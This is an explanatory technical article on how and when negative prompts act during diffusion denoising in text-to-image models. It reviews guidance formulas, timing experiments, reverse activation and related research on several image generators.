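# When negative prompts take effect during diffusion denoising

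## How a negative prompt enters each denoising step

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture by gradually removing noise from a grid of random numbers. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the grid, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. Step 1 works on nearly pure noise, and after some tens of steps a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, the openly released family of models used in much of the research on negative prompts, runs these steps on a compressed version of the picture, then decodes the result into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design.

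The user describes the wanted picture in a positive prompt. Many programs also accept a negative prompt, which names what the picture should not show. Negation inside the positive prompt often fails. In an example from Stable Diffusion Art's *How does negative prompt work?*, asking Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a portrait of a man "without mustache" gave more prominent mustaches than asking for a portrait of a man. Keeping the plain request and putting "mustache" in the negative prompt gave some men without mustaches.

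The software applies a negative prompt with a subtraction at every denoising step. It can also skip the subtraction at some steps, and the choice of steps changes the image.

### From noise to picture

To train the network, developers take a real picture x₀, mix random noise ε into it and have the network estimate the noise. A number called the timestep, t, sets the proportions. It runs from 1000 (almost all noise) down to 0 (the clean picture):

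xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The values of ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") come from a fixed list, the noise schedule, and √ᾱₜ is the weight of the picture in the mixture. The network's estimate of ε is the noise prediction. Anyone who has it can solve the equation for x₀ and get the predicted clean image, the finished picture that the model would guess from the current noisy one. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, give it as follows (they write plain α for ᾱ):

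predicted clean image = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise prediction) / √ᾱₜ

At first this guess is vague. In *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion so that its first step actually operated on pure noise. The first guess was then almost the same for any noise, roughly an average of the pictures that fit the prompt. Differences between runs began at the second step.

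The sampler, which is the part of the software that runs the loop, does not stop at the guess. It puts noise back in, slightly less than before, and hands the result to the next step. In the deterministic sampler of Song and colleagues:

next image = √ᾱ(next) · predicted clean image + √(1 − ᾱ(next)) · noise prediction

Other samplers add a little fresh random noise as well.

Chaining these updates from the first step to the last gives the final picture as the rescaled starting noise minus a weighted sum of all the noise predictions. Each prediction's weight is the amount by which the noise-to-signal ratio √(1 − ᾱ)/√ᾱ falls during that step. For Stable Diffusion in 30 steps, the weight is about 0.86 at step 5, 0.17 at step 15 and 0.08 at step 25. A change of a given size in the noise prediction therefore has about five times as much direct effect on the final picture at step 5 as at step 15.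 The change also alters the network's input image at every later step, and later predictions may add to the change or undo it.

### How words reach the image

The network takes in the prompt through cross-attention layers. For every region of the noisy image, such a layer computes a list of numbers called a query; for every word of the prompt (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) it computes a key and a value. With Q, K and V for the three collections and d for the length of a key, the layer's output is

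softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The cross-attention layer compares each image region's query with each word's key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1 across the words. It then gives each region an average of the words' values, using those weights. A word's weights across all regions form its cross-attention map. Because the queries come from the current noisy image, the map of a word such as "glasses" changes from step to step.

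### Classifier-free guidance

On its own, a noise prediction made with a prompt tends to give pictures that fit the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the description for a random share of the examples, so that one network can predict noise with a description or without one. At each step the sampler then obtains both predictions and extrapolates:

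guided prediction = (1 + w) · ε(positive) − w · ε(empty)

ε(positive) is the noise prediction given the positive prompt, and ε(empty) is the prediction given an empty text. When w = 0, the sampler uses the positive prediction unchanged. When w is larger, it goes past the positive prediction, continuing in the direction from the empty prediction to the positive one. Ho and Salimans motivate the formula with an imaginary classifier: guidance favours images from which the description would be easy to recognise, which reduces variety. They also point out that the difference between two outputs of a real network need not match any classifier, so the argument doesn't guarantee that guidance works this way.

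Most software uses the equivalent form ε(empty) + s · [ε(positive) − ε(empty)], where s = 1 + w. Lin and colleagues use s = 7.5, which corresponds to w = 6.5. Papers use the letter w for both scales, so a value copied from one of them can be off by one.

### Two ways to subtract the unwanted thing

The common form of negative guidance puts the negative prompt where the empty text was:

(1 + w) · ε(positive) − w · ε(negative)

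Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this form in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. This form needs no extra computation, because the sampler makes two predictions per step anyway.

The other form keeps the empty text and subtracts a separate term with its own strength λ:

ε(positive) − λ · [ε(negative) − ε(empty)]

The first term here is usually a prediction to which the sampler has already applied classifier-free guidance. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern in a safety method. Its negative text is a fixed list of unsafe subjects, from "hate" to "cruelty". The strength varies across elements of the image, and a threshold test sets it to zero wherever the positive prompt is not moving the image towards those subjects. The method needs three predictions per step instead of two, but the user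 can still enter an ordinary negative prompt.

The two forms are closer than they look. Write P for ε(positive) − ε(empty), which is what the positive prompt adds, and N for ε(negative) − ε(empty), which is what the negative prompt adds. The first form is then

ε(empty) + (1 + w) · P − w · N

and the second, with a guided positive prediction, is

ε(empty) + (1 + w) · P − λ · N

The two forms are identical when λ = w. The second form also lets λ differ from w and vary across the image and the denoising steps, while the positive prompt keeps its full strength.

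That freedom matters most when the positive prompt asks for the unwanted thing, so that P and N are nearly the same. The first form then leaves approximately ε(empty) + N, which equals ε(negative), the ordinary prediction for the thing the user wanted to remove. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) calls this guidance collapse and proposes adding s · [ε(positive) − ε(negative)] to the empty prediction instead. This is the second form with λ = 1 + w, and it differs from the first only by leaving out one N. When P equals N, it leaves ε(empty), a prediction tied to neither text. This case matters in practice because Jain and colleagues found that the gap between the positive and negative predictions was smaller throughout denoising for adversarial prompts, written to get past a filter, than for harmless ones.

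### The two prompts meet only in the subtraction

Both formulas compute the negative prompt's noise prediction separately from the positive prompt's. The code in *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a programming notebook, shows this separation for ordinary guidance. At each step, it duplicates the current noisy image, runs the two copies through the network, one with the prompt and one with empty text, and splits the output into two noise predictions before combining them. The procedure is the same when a negative prompt replaces the empty text. Ban and colleagues stress that the words of each prompt attend to the same noisy image independently, and that the prompts interact at each step only through the subtraction. The positive prompt therefore affects the negative prediction only through the image produced by earlier steps.

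Suppose that, for one element of the noise prediction, the empty text gives 0.10 and the positive prompt gives 0.30. With w = 6.5, ordinary guidance yields 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.10 = 1.60. If the negative prompt gives 0.25, because the network detects the unwanted thing in the image, the result drops to about 0.63. If the negative prompt gives 0.10, the same as the empty text, the result stays at 1.60 and the negative prompt has no effect. A negative prompt can therefore cancel part of the positive prompt's effect only where and when the network's response to it overlaps with what the positive prompt is adding to the image. Ban and colleagues use this to explain the delay they observed before negative prompts act on the right part of a picture.

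### What changes when the switch flips

Switching off the first form normally means replacing the negative prompt with the empty text again. Guidance towards the positive prompt continues at the same w, but the comparison is now with the empty text, so the guided prediction jumps by w · N in one step. At a scale of 7.5, that is six and a half times the negative prompt's own contribution. Some programs might instead turn guidance off altogether by setting w to 0, which also removes the amplification of the positive prompt. The two operations give different pictures, so a description such as "guidance off after step 10" is incomplete unless it specifies which one was used.

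Setting λ to 0 switches off the second form. The positive side of the formula stays the same, and the prediction changes by the previous value of λ · N. A sampler can then skip the third prediction, which reduces the computation at that step by a third. If λ can take any value, it can also be changed gradually over several steps.

Some methods carry information from one step to the next, so guidance calculated before it is first applied can still affect later steps. Schramowski and colleagues add a momentum term, a running average of past safety guidance, which builds up during the opening steps while the guidance is still off. When the guidance starts, it includes the momentum accumulated over those steps.

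### Step number, timestep and noise level

A moment in denoising can be identified by its step number, timestep or noise level. The step number counts passes of the loop from the start, so it rises. The timestep t is the index from training, so it falls from 1000 to 0, or from 1 to 0 in papers that normalise it. The noise level is the mixture of picture and noise at that moment. The symbol t does not always mean the timestep. Schramowski and colleagues keep their safety term off while "t < δ", which leaves out the opening steps only if t counts steps upward from the start.

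A sampler can use 30 or 50 evenly spaced timesteps even if the model was trained on 1000. Song and colleagues showed that this is possible because the training objective depends only on the mixture at each timestep, not on the route between timesteps. They also found that runs of different lengths from the same starting noise produce pictures with similar large-scale features, which gives some reason to expect a moment in a 30-step run to correspond to the moment with the same t in a 50-step run.

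| Timestep t | Step of 30 | Step of 50 | Weight of the picture, √ᾱ | Picture's share of the variance, ᾱ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | starting noise | starting noise | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 900 | 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 833 | 5 | 8 | 0.17 | 3% |
| 800 | 6 | 10 | 0.19 | 4% |
| 780 | 7 | 11 | 0.21 | 4% |
| 700 | 9 | 15 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 667 | 10 | 17 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 600 | 12 | 20 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 500 | 15 | 25 | 0.53 | 28% |
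| 333 | 20 | 33 | 0.73 | 54% |
| 167 | 25 | 42 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Step numbers in the table are rounded to the nearest whole number. The last two columns follow from the noise schedule that Lin and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion, and the variance column assumes that the picture and the noise have the same spread. The picture accounts for 3% of the variance after a sixth of the run and little more than a quarter halfway through, at t = 500.

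The step columns use the spacing that Lin and colleagues call "leading", in which step k of N runs at about t = 1000 × (1 − k/N). Under their preferred "trailing" spacing, the first step runs at t = 1000 and each later step runs at the noisier timestep that leading spacing gives the step before it, so step 5 of 30 runs at t = 867. Rounding in the software can shift a step by several more timesteps. Samplers with uneven spacing need their own conversion, which can be read reliably from the list of timesteps the program uses.

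Even the same t can mean a different noise level in another model. Under the older linear schedule, which Lin and colleagues list alongside Stable Diffusion's, the picture's weight at t = 500 is 0.28 instead of 0.53. A rule such as "start at t = 500" would therefore take effect when the picture has about half the weight it has in Stable Diffusion.

### When to start, when to stop, how hard to push

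Negative guidance requires a guidance schedule, which consists of a guidance window (the steps at which guidance starts and stops) and a strength for each step in between. Most programs apply the negative prompt at constant strength from the first step to the last, though few users choose this schedule deliberately.

Lin and colleagues found that a large guidance scale inflates the values of the guided prediction and overexposes the picture. To correct this, they rescale the prediction so that its spread moves part of the way back to that of the positive prediction. Raising the guidance scale to make up for a poorly chosen starting step therefore risks overexposing the picture.

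*Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) steers images with a learned "safe" direction instead of a negative prompt. In its 50-step tests, starting the steering at step 15 (t = 700) worked best overall, though the best step varied by prompt. Starting much earlier changed the subject of the image, and late starts came after the main details had formed. Schramowski and colleagues likewise recommend leaving the safety term off for the first 5 to 20 steps so that an initial image can form, but never for more than half the run.

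The most protective of the four settings applies the safety term from the first step. The weakest setting waits 15 steps, and classifiers flagged 29% of its test images as inappropriate, compared with 39% without the safety term. The next three settings wait 10, 7 and 0 steps, and 19%, 13% and 9% of their images were flagged. The strength and threshold also increase with each setting, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement is due to starting earlier.

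## Measuring when a negative prompt starts to act

A negative prompt applied from step 1 may not remove anything at that step. Ban and colleagues studied when the removal begins. They released their study in June 2024 and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision on 2 October 2024, under the shorter title *When and How do negative prompts take effect?*. All their experiments use Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps.

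Two measurements tested when a negative prompt starts to act. The first recorded, step by step, how strongly the image responds to the negative word. The second switched the negative prompt on at different steps and counted how many steps it needed to remove an object. Both gave evidence of what is called the delayed effect, in which a negative prompt acts only after the positive prompt has begun to form the content that the user wants removed. The critical step is when the negative prompt first responds to the right part of the image.

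### Following one word through the run

Stable Diffusion has many cross-attention layers, which work at different resolutions, so a single step yields many maps for the same word. Ban and colleagues resize these maps to a common size and average them. They take this procedure from DAAM, an earlier method for visualising attention. Their one change is to keep a separate map for each step, because averaging over all the steps, as DAAM does, would hide the timing.

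Repeating the measurement requires running the sampler with both prompts and saving the maps from the positive and negative passes separately. The result is the first step at which the chosen word's map highlights the place where the object belongs, such as the face for "glasses".

For an image of a woman with glasses, the map for the positive word "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps (by about t = 867). The map for the same word in the negative prompt reached her head only at step 8 (t = 733). Adjectives in negative prompts also lagged. When "rusty" was the negative prompt for a picture of a coin, its map fell on the coin only after the coin had appeared.

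The critical step varies from run to run. In one successful removal of a potted plant, the map of the negative word first covered the plant's position between steps 4 and 7. In a failed removal, the map reached the right corner of the picture only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete and the subtraction could change little more than fine details. A single figure such as "step 5" or "step 8" is therefore an average or an example, and other prompts and seeds will give other values.

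### The ratio r_t

To put a number on the response, Ban and colleagues compare the negative word with the most closely related word in the positive prompt. For "glasses" they chose "woman". At each step they compute

r_t = Σₖ ‖F⁻ₖ‖ / Σₖ ‖F⁺ₖ‖

Here F⁻ₖ is the map of the negative word in cross-attention layer k at that step, F⁺ₖ is the map of the related positive word in the same layer, and the sums run over the layers. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the map. The subscript t counts steps from the start of the run, unlike the timestep used elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means the image responds more strongly to the negative word than to its positive counterpart.

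The paper's text describes r_t as a ratio of mean squared values, but its formula uses norms. With a single layer, squaring would turn a ratio of 1.2 into 1.44 and leave the peak at the same step. With many layers, the two versions could also peak at different steps, so anyone who repeats the calculation should state which one they used.

Ban and colleagues computed r_t for 10 prompt pairs, using 10 random seeds (numbers that fix the starting noise), and averaged the curves over the seeds. They treated negative prompts that are nouns naming an object to remove separately from those that are adjectives, such as "ugly", meant to improve the look of the picture.

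For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked at step 5 (t = 833) and then fell. According to Ban and colleagues, the negative prediction at first tends to form its object in the middle of the picture, whatever the positive prompt is about. They say the response peaks when the negative prediction begins to follow the layout that the positive prompt is creating, then falls because the object is fading from the picture.

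For adjectives, the ratio started below 1, because the object they describe did not exist yet. It levelled off around step 10 (t = 667), after the object had become clear. It did not fall later, which makes sense because removing the rust leaves the coin in the picture.

Ban and colleagues use the peak of r_t to locate the critical step, but it is an indirect measure. The critical step depends on where in the image the word responds, and the norm of the word's attention map doesn't record location. If a word has a weight of 0.5 in each of four regions and zero elsewhere, the norm of its map is 1, whether those regions cover the face or an empty corner. This may partly explain why the average for nouns peaks at step 5, while the attention for "glasses" reaches the face only at step 8. A more direct measure would be the share of the word's total attention that falls inside the object's outline,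 computed at every step. The outline can come from a picture made with the same seed and no negative prompt.

The height of the curve also needs careful interpretation. The words in a prompt share each region's attention, so a word's map depends partly on the other words, and maps from a one-word negative prompt and a twelve-word positive prompt are not directly comparable. The change in r_t within one run is therefore more informative than its level. However, r_t can rise because the response to "glasses" grows or because the response to "woman" shrinks, and plotting the numerator and denominator separately would show which changed.

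### Why the negative word lags

In the "glasses" example, the negative prompt acts late because the network processes the two prompts separately. It processes "woman" and "glasses" together in the positive prompt, so it can place glasses on the face as it starts to form it. The negative pass can locate the face only after earlier steps have made it detectable in the noise. The picture's share of the variance grows from about 2% at step 4 to about 6% at step 8.

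If this explanation is right, letting the two prompts share information within a step should shorten the lag. Ban and colleagues suggest more interaction of this kind as a remedy but did not test it. Some later methods include it. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with FLUX-dev, a newer image generator from Black Forest Labs. Their negative branch reuses the positive branch's internal image features, and only the text side differs. When they removed this sharing, the negative guidance acted in the wrong places and left distortions shaped like handbags and lampposts. That result fits the idea that a negative prompt processed on its own is poorly aligned with the picture, but Ko and colleagues did not measure whether sharing makes the negative word line up with its target at an earlier step.

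### Switching the negative prompt on late

Attention maps show a response inside the network. The other measurement tests the finished picture. Ban and colleagues varied the step at which the negative prompt starts and counted the consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. A reader could repeat the test like this:

1. Choose a positive prompt and a seed for which the finished picture contains the object when no negative prompt is in use.
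2. Choose a start step k, and use the empty text in place of the negative prompt before it.
3. From step k, use the negative prompt for m consecutive steps, then return to the empty text for the rest of the run.
4. Begin with m = 1 and increase m until the finished picture no longer contains the object. If the object survives even when the negative prompt stays on to the last step, record a failure.
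5. Repeat for other values of k with the same prompts, seed and guidance scale.

A few values of m beyond the first that works are worth trying. A negative prompt that stops after a few early steps can create the object it names (reverse activation), so a longer window may not give a cleaner picture than a shorter one. Testing every possible window in a 30-step run takes 465 pictures for each combination of prompts and seed.

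Ban and colleagues plotted the number of steps needed against the start step and found U-shaped curves, with their lowest point around step 5. The figures below are for the curve they describe in detail.

| Start of the negative prompt | Timestep t at the start | Steps needed | Last step used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 967 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Step 6 | 800 | about 4 | about 9 |
| After step 11 | below 633 | removal fails | none |

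The last column follows from the two before it. Removal takes 4 steps when the negative prompt starts at step 6 and 10 steps when it starts at step 1, but both windows finish near step 10. Starting five steps earlier did not make the removal happen sooner.

Suppose that removing the object takes four fully effective steps, as the start at step 6 suggests. If steps 1 to 5 had no effect, a negative prompt started at step 1 would take nine steps to remove the object. If each of those five steps were half as effective as a later one, together they would equal two and a half later steps, and the object would be gone after seven steps. The measured figure is about ten, so for this curve the first five steps added almost nothing to the removal, and the left arm of the U mostly reflects time before the negative prompt could act.

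The right arm rises for a different reason. When the negative prompt starts after the lowest point, the object is already more fully formed, so negative guidance of the same strength removes less of it. After step 11, the picture's shape and structure are largely settled, and Ban and colleagues found that the negative prompt could no longer remove the object. They later adopted steps 5 to 15 as their default window.

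Applying the negative prompt in the early steps does not affect the object's removal, but the subtraction still changes the noise prediction from step 1 onwards, which can alter the layout of the picture. A user who wants to keep the rest of the picture therefore has a reason to leave the negative prompt off during those steps. Someone who only wants the object gone, and who keeps the negative prompt on until step 10 or later, gains little by delaying its start.

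### How much weight the numbers can bear

The switching test is stronger evidence than attention maps because it changes one thing and checks the result. A large attention weight means that a word contributes a large share of one layer's output, but later layers can amplify or cancel that contribution. The negative prompt changes the picture through the difference between noise predictions, multiplied by the guidance scale. A map that shows high attention on the face is good evidence that the network has linked "glasses" to the face, but the failed removals show that this doesn't guarantee the glasses will disappear.

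The measure r_t is also circular. The negative prompt is active while its attention is being recorded, so the curve shows both the response and the effects of earlier responses. One way to avoid this is to compute the negative prediction at every step without subtracting it, so that the object forms undisturbed. Ban and colleagues did this for a different quantity in the same study. Doing the same for r_t would show whether the fall after step 5 comes from the object's disappearance.

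Ten prompt pairs is a small sample, and averaging over seeds hides how much individual runs differ. The average could peak at step 5 even if many runs peak at step 3 or step 8. The figures of 10 and 4 steps come from one curve, although the other curves also reach their lowest point at around step 5. The measurement also depends on someone judging when an object is gone, so a half-erased pair of glasses could shift the result by a step.

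The number of steps needed probably also depends on the guidance scale. A larger scale increases the negative prompt's contribution at each step, so an effect that takes four steps at one setting might take three or six at another. If the delay occurs because the face isn't visible yet, the position of the lowest point should depend less on the scale.

Finally, all of these results come from one model and one run length. For the same model, it is reasonable to convert the step numbers to a longer run by matching timesteps, but Ban and colleagues did not test this.

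### Later work on other models

No one appears to have repeated either measurement on SDXL, the larger successor to Stable Diffusion 2, or on the diffusion transformers and flow models that have since replaced it in much research. Diffusion transformers usually process text and image together in the same attention layers. Flow models predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should change, instead of the noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-dev are flow models built on diffusion transformers. Several later papers build on the delayed effect, and a few of them contain partial evidence.

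Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, looked at attention to a negative word in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a version designed to finish in a few steps. With "umbrella" as the negative prompt, the regions above people's heads responded strongly at steps 4 and 5. Umbrellas appeared there when Guo and Du turned their guidance off, but not when they turned it on. This is the same kind of observation as the map of "glasses" reaching the face, this time in a transformer. But it is a single example with no matching map for a positive word, so it can't be used to measure a lag between the two. Their method also puts both prompts in the same attention computation, whereas Ban and colleagues studied prompts processed separately.

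The attention measurement is hard to repeat on recent models because fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores the full attention maps, and storing them would take a great deal of memory. Guo and Du had this problem, so they computed only the raw match between image regions and negative words, before the softmax that turns matches into weights. These values can show which image regions match a word, but they can't replace the weights in the formula for r_t.

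*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing timing on a flow model. It describes a method for making Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produce unusual objects, such as pets that resemble no known animal. At each of 28 steps, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, identifies the object in the predicted clean image. If the answer is "cat", the software adds "cat" to the negative prompt. Each word thus takes effect at about the time its object becomes recognisable.

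Golan and colleagues then collected all the negative words from a run and repeated the run with the whole list active from the start. The results were less original. For example, a bag that had flower ornaments and an unusual shape in the first run looked like an ordinary plastic bag in the second. They conclude that the same negative words steer poorly when applied at the wrong time, which agrees with the delayed effect. However, the repeated run also gives the early steps a longer list of words, which alone could weaken the effect of each word. The comparison also concerns originality rather than removal, and the evidence for it consists of example pictures.

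In the same work, the vision-language model's answers within the first 3 to 5 steps agreed with the content of the finished picture about 90% of the time, so recognisable content can exist that early in a flow model. Guidance during only the first 10 to 15 of the 28 steps steered the pictures well enough. This is broadly consistent with the failure of late starts in Stable Diffusion 2, although it tests when to stop guidance and doesn't establish the best time to start.

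Ko and colleagues report results for only one starting step per model. They apply negative guidance from the third of 28 steps in FLUX-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from the first of 4 steps in FLUX-schnell, a faster version of FLUX. The third of 28 steps roughly corresponds to step 3 of 30, which is earlier than the lowest point of the U-shaped curve. Their method removed the unwanted object from most of the test images, but without a comparison, we can't tell whether starting at the third step is better than starting at the first or the sixth.

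Their experiments provide much of what a proper repetition would need. They assembled 200 prompts, each with an object that FLUX-dev tends to add unasked, such as a bathtub in "A bathroom". They also tested an automatic judge of whether the object is absent, which agreed with human raters on 91% of 120 images. The object was absent from 71% of FLUX-dev's images with an ordinary negative prompt, compared with 14% without one, so negative prompts work well enough on FLUX-dev for someone to measure when they start working. Trying all 406 possible windows of a 28-step run would take a little under six hours per prompt and seed on one graphics card, at the 50 seconds per image that Ko and colleagues report for this kind of guidance.

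FLUX-schnell is poorly suited to this test. An ordinary negative prompt raised the share of images without the object only from 25% to 31% and severely damaged image quality. Four steps would also be too few to locate a delay. The test isn't possible as it stands on the later FLUX.2, because that model does not support negative prompts. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, last updated in June 2026, advises users to describe what they want instead, for example "empty street" in place of "no people".

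*Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) cites the findings from image generation as background and adds no new test of them. In its summary, negative prompts may introduce the unwanted feature when restricted to early steps, remove it in the middle steps and do almost nothing in the late ones.

*Not All Steps Matter* (November 2026) limits how far the finding about the first five steps can be generalized. It tests spectral control, a different way of removing a concept, on P4D, a set of adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. Suppressing the concept at every step lowered the attack success rate, the share of prompts that still produce an unsafe image, from 70% to 19%. Suppressing it only during steps 0 to 5 lowered the rate to 38%, achieving 62% of the full reduction. Suppression during steps 20 to 30 lowered it by only about 2 percentage points.

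In both sets of experiments, the last third of the run contributed little to removal. The results for the first steps differ sharply, plausibly because the methods differ. A negative prompt's prediction can line up with the unwanted object only after the picture has partly formed. *Not All Steps Matter* did not rely on a negative prompt, and its suppression was already effective at the start. The early steps can therefore strongly affect whether a concept appears, even though an ordinary negative prompt did almost nothing during those steps in the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.

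## How cancellation removes a concept, and how early use can create one

A negative prompt works by subtraction, so it can remove an object only if its noise prediction and the positive prompt's both push towards that object in the same place and cancel out. Ban and colleagues call this neutralization. They also describe a side effect called reverse activation, in which a negative prompt that runs for only the first few steps can put the object it names into a picture that would otherwise not contain it.

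### Cancellation in numbers

When w = 7, the guided prediction is 8 times the positive prediction minus 7 times the negative one. A real noise prediction consists of thousands of numbers, but this example assumes that one component represents the unwanted object in one region of the picture. A value of 1 means an ordinary push towards the object, and 0 means no push.

| Push from the positive prompt | Push from the negative prompt | Guided result |
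|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (empty text) | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | −7 |

With empty text in place of the negative prompt, guidance amplifies the push towards the object eightfold. If the response to the negative prompt is as strong as the response to the positive one, the push drops to 8 − 7 = 1. This equals the push that the positive prompt would give without guidance, and the object disappears only if that push is too weak to form it. For the push to reach zero, the negative response would have to be 8/7, or about 1.14, times the positive one.

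The fourth row is closer to everyday use, where the unwanted object is something the model tends to add without being asked. The prompt "woman" may push weakly towards glasses, while the negative prompt "glasses" pushes strongly. The result is below zero, so the step moves the picture away from glasses.

Cancellation also depends on location. Suppose the object is forming in the lower right corner, but the negative prompt responds in the centre. In the corner the sum is 8 × 1 − 7 × 0 = 8, so the object forms at full strength. In the centre the sum is 8 × 0 − 7 × 1 = −7, which pushes the image strongly away from an object that isn't there.

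The leftover 1 is an instance of guidance collapse, which Jain and colleagues designed their formula to avoid. In the example, their formula would leave 0 + 8 × (1 − 1) = 0. They compared it with the standard formula on the prompt "photo of a guitar", with "guitar" as the negative prompt. Their version stayed farther from the negative prediction, mainly in the later steps.

The same arithmetic may explain some failures in newer models. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 drawing a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear despite a negative prompt naming it. The positive prompts also named the animal, in sentences stating that it could not be seen anywhere. If the models ignored the negation in those sentences, both prompts would have pushed towards the animal, as in the third row of the table.

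### Four runs and a hypothesis

Ban and colleagues present neutralization as a hypothesis and support it with attention maps from two successful removals and two failures. The negative word's attention reached the object earlier in the successes. In the potted-plant example, it did so between steps 4 and 7 in the success and at step 8 in the failure.

Four runs are too few to establish a rule. Attention maps also can't show the cancellation, which takes place between noise predictions. A researcher could test for it directly by recording both predictions in the object's region, subtracting the empty-text prediction from each, and checking whether the remainders match better in successful removals than in failed ones.

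The negative prompt might instead steer the image away from the object early, so that the object never starts to form. This is probably not the full explanation, because in the switching test a negative prompt that started at step 6 still removed the object.

Models that finish in a few steps provide indirect support for neutralization. Guo and Du applied ordinary negative guidance to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with 4 steps and a guidance scale of 2.8. The positive prompt described a Canadian winter landscape and the negative prompt included "lake". The lake stayed, and the colours became badly oversaturated. Guo and Du cite earlier work on one-step models, in which the output looked like a mixture of both prompts because the two predictions, computed independently, did not neutralize each other. These results are consistent with neutralization failing when the negative prediction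 has no time to line up with the picture. However, these models are trained to run without classifier-free guidance, so adding it could spoil the result on its own.

Guo and Du also show what partial cancellation can look like. When they put "car" in the negative prompt for pictures mainly of a car, the car still appeared in a semi-abstract form. Their method cancels inside the attention layers instead of between noise predictions, so the result is only analogous to the second row of the table.

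### A rival account of the delay

In *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation of why negative prompts act late. They study video generators, using negative prompts that describe physically implausible events. They argue that the positive and negative predictions differ little in the early steps, because the image is still almost pure noise. By the time the difference has grown, the positive prompt has already laid out the scene, so the negative prompt can weaken unwanted content but can't prevent it.

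This seems to contradict neutralization, in which the predictions cancel best when they are nearly equal. The conflict comes partly from the choice of baseline. If both prompts give 1, the result is 1, which is the same as the positive prediction alone but 7 less than the 8 that ordinary guidance gives. If both prompts give 0, the difference between them is just as small, but there is nothing to cancel. We therefore can't use the size of the difference to judge whether a negative prompt is working. A better indicator is how far the negative prediction is from the empty-text prediction.

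Hao and colleagues propose two changes and report that both help. They rescale the difference to a constant size from the first step, and they use the negative prompt to denoise a separate copy of the video, so that the positive prompt's early influence doesn't bias it. If a negative prompt has to respond to its target in the shared image to remove it, using a separate copy should make the removal fail. But their negative prompts describe the same objects and scene as the positive ones, so the copy may end up with a similar layout. A one-word negative prompt such as "glasses" would constrain the copy's layout much less.

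### Glasses from a negative prompt

In one of Ban and colleagues' examples, the positive prompt alone produces a picture without glasses. When they add "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first 3 of 30 steps (down to t = 900), the finished picture contains glasses. When they keep the negative prompt on for much longer, the glasses are absent again. They give two examples of this effect, so it is unclear how often it happens.

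Unwanted objects can also appear for other reasons, such as a positive prompt that names the object in a negation. When Ko and colleagues added "without" and the object's name to the prompts for FLUX-dev, the share of images free of the object fell from 14% to 4%. To identify reverse activation, a tester needs three images made from the same seed and the same positive prompt, which must not mention the object. The object should be missing with no negative prompt, present when the negative prompt covers only the first steps, and missing when it covers most of the run.

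This result is surprising given the arithmetic of guidance. The picture would not have contained glasses, so the early steps resemble the last row of the table, with a guided result of −7. Taken alone, those steps should move the picture away from glasses. By the weights given for the deterministic sampler, the first 3 steps of a 30-step run in Stable Diffusion carry about 40% of the total direct effect on the final picture. If glasses appear, the cause must be how the network responds to the altered image in later steps.

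### The energy barrier

Ban and colleagues explain that response with an imagined landscape in which each possible image has a height, called its energy. Images that resemble the training pictures have low energy, and those that do not have high energy. A clear blue sky lies in one valley, and a sky with a sharply drawn Eiffel Tower lies in another. The ridge between them consists of images with a blurry outline of a tower, which are rare among training pictures. The model's general knowledge of pictures pulls an image downhill, and the prompts also push it.

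If neither prompt mentions a tower, denoising returns the image to plain sky. If the positive prompt asks for a tower, it pushes the image far enough toward one that further denoising completes it.

When only the negative prompt names the tower, it pushes the image far in the opposite direction. Ban and colleagues argue that this also produces a tower-like pattern, since subtracting a tower's shape from an even background leaves a visible outline just as adding it does. The model's general knowledge then pulls the image strongly towards the tower. The subtraction counteracts this pull while the negative prompt is active, but once the negative prompt stops, the pull carries the image over the ridge.

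The landscape is an illustration, and a ridge is hard to reconcile with measurements of what models learn about very noisy images. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application*, Wang and Vastola (2023) took three small image generators that work without text and compared the direction in which each network moves a noisy image with the direction given by a simple formula. The formula treats all the training pictures as one Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud described only by its average and its spread in each direction. At most noise levels, the formula accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the networks' output.

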